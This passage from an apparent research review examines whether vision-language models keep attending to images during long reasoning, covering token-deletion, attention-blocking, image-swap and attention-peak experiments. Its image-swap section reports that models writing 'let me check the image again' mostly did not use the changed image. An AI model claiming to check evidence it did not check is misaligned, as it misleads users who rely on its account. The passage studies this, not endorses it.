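In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tested eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, deleting all visual tokens after a model had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens. Accuracy usually dropped little when they deleted the visual tokens at about 200 tokens or later, but many answers had already ended by then. On one test, InternVL3.5-8B's answers were so short that deletion at 200 tokens saved nothing by the researchers' own measure, so its unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether it still needed the visual tokens. Deletion could still reduce accuracy when answers were longer. For example, deletion at 200 tokens lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 51.6% to 46.0%.

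The content of the text a model has already written seems to matter more than its length in determining whether the model keeps using the image. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects of a given colour in drawings. When it answered immediately, it needed the image only while processing the question. When it reasoned step by step, blocking its answer tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy.

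The researchers then chose when to apply the block based on the content of each answer. The block lowered accuracy just before the model first wrote a colour it needed, but had no measurable effect once the necessary colours were in the text. Replacing the picture's stored states with those from a picture with a different count likewise shifted answers towards the new count only at the earlier point. The model appears to read the colours from the image, write them down and then use that text, though it may also have settled on an answer by the later point.

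The model also got visual information from sources other than the written words. Osaka and colleagues made it continue from the same 64 tokens of text and varied whether the question's tokens could attend to the image. Blocking the image afterwards lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% when they could and from 80% to 66% when they could not. The text-mediated route therefore still seems to help in longer answers. The timing results come only from Qwen2.5-VL-32B and only from drawings.

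A model that relies on its earlier reasoning may miss a change in the image. Shi and colleagues let 15 open models reason about one image, swapped it for a similar one with a different answer, and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again". The largest reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but 34.1% after the swap. Its accuracy recovered to 85.4% when a user asked it to look again in a separate message. Of the two 32-billion-parameter models, the one trained to reason at length dropped 48.3 points and the ordinary one dropped 17.9.

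The models could evidently use the new image, but mostly didn't when the prompt to look again came in their own text. This situation is unusual because images don't normally change halfway through an answer, and earlier notes are usually a good guide. Still, a model's statement that it is checking the image is poor evidence that it did.

However, attention to the image sometimes rises again during generation. *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identified moments when it rose above its average over the previous 16 tokens. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, blocking attention to the image at these peaks lowered accuracy more than blocking it at other moments, and adding peaks to failed answers corrected some of them. A few attention heads accounted for most of the effect. These results are compatible with a general decline in attention to the image, because a model may need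 to attend to it only briefly, a few times. Giving these moments more credit during reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on a hallucination test to 66.6%, compared with 62.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

*From Illusion to Intention* (2025) describes zooming as a way to recover fine details that the encoder lost at its original resolution. A detail missing from the first set of visual tokens may be present in the next, so researchers would have to check at each step whether the model lacked the evidence or had it but didn't use it. The image-removal and swap experiments gave each model a fixed picture, so they did not test this.

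### Closed models

Shi and colleagues excluded closed models because the procedure requires a model to continue a partly written answer with a different image, which those models do not support. Patching and knockouts need even more access. Outsiders can still compare a closed model's answers, as Venhoff and colleagues did when they asked GPT-4o about entities given by name and by picture, but they can't locate the step where recall fails from answers alone.

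Developers can examine their own models, but Anthropic's note on visual features in Claude covers only drawings made of text, so it doesn't show how Claude represents a photograph. OpenAI's work on multimodal neurons used real images, but the model was CLIP, which does not generate text.
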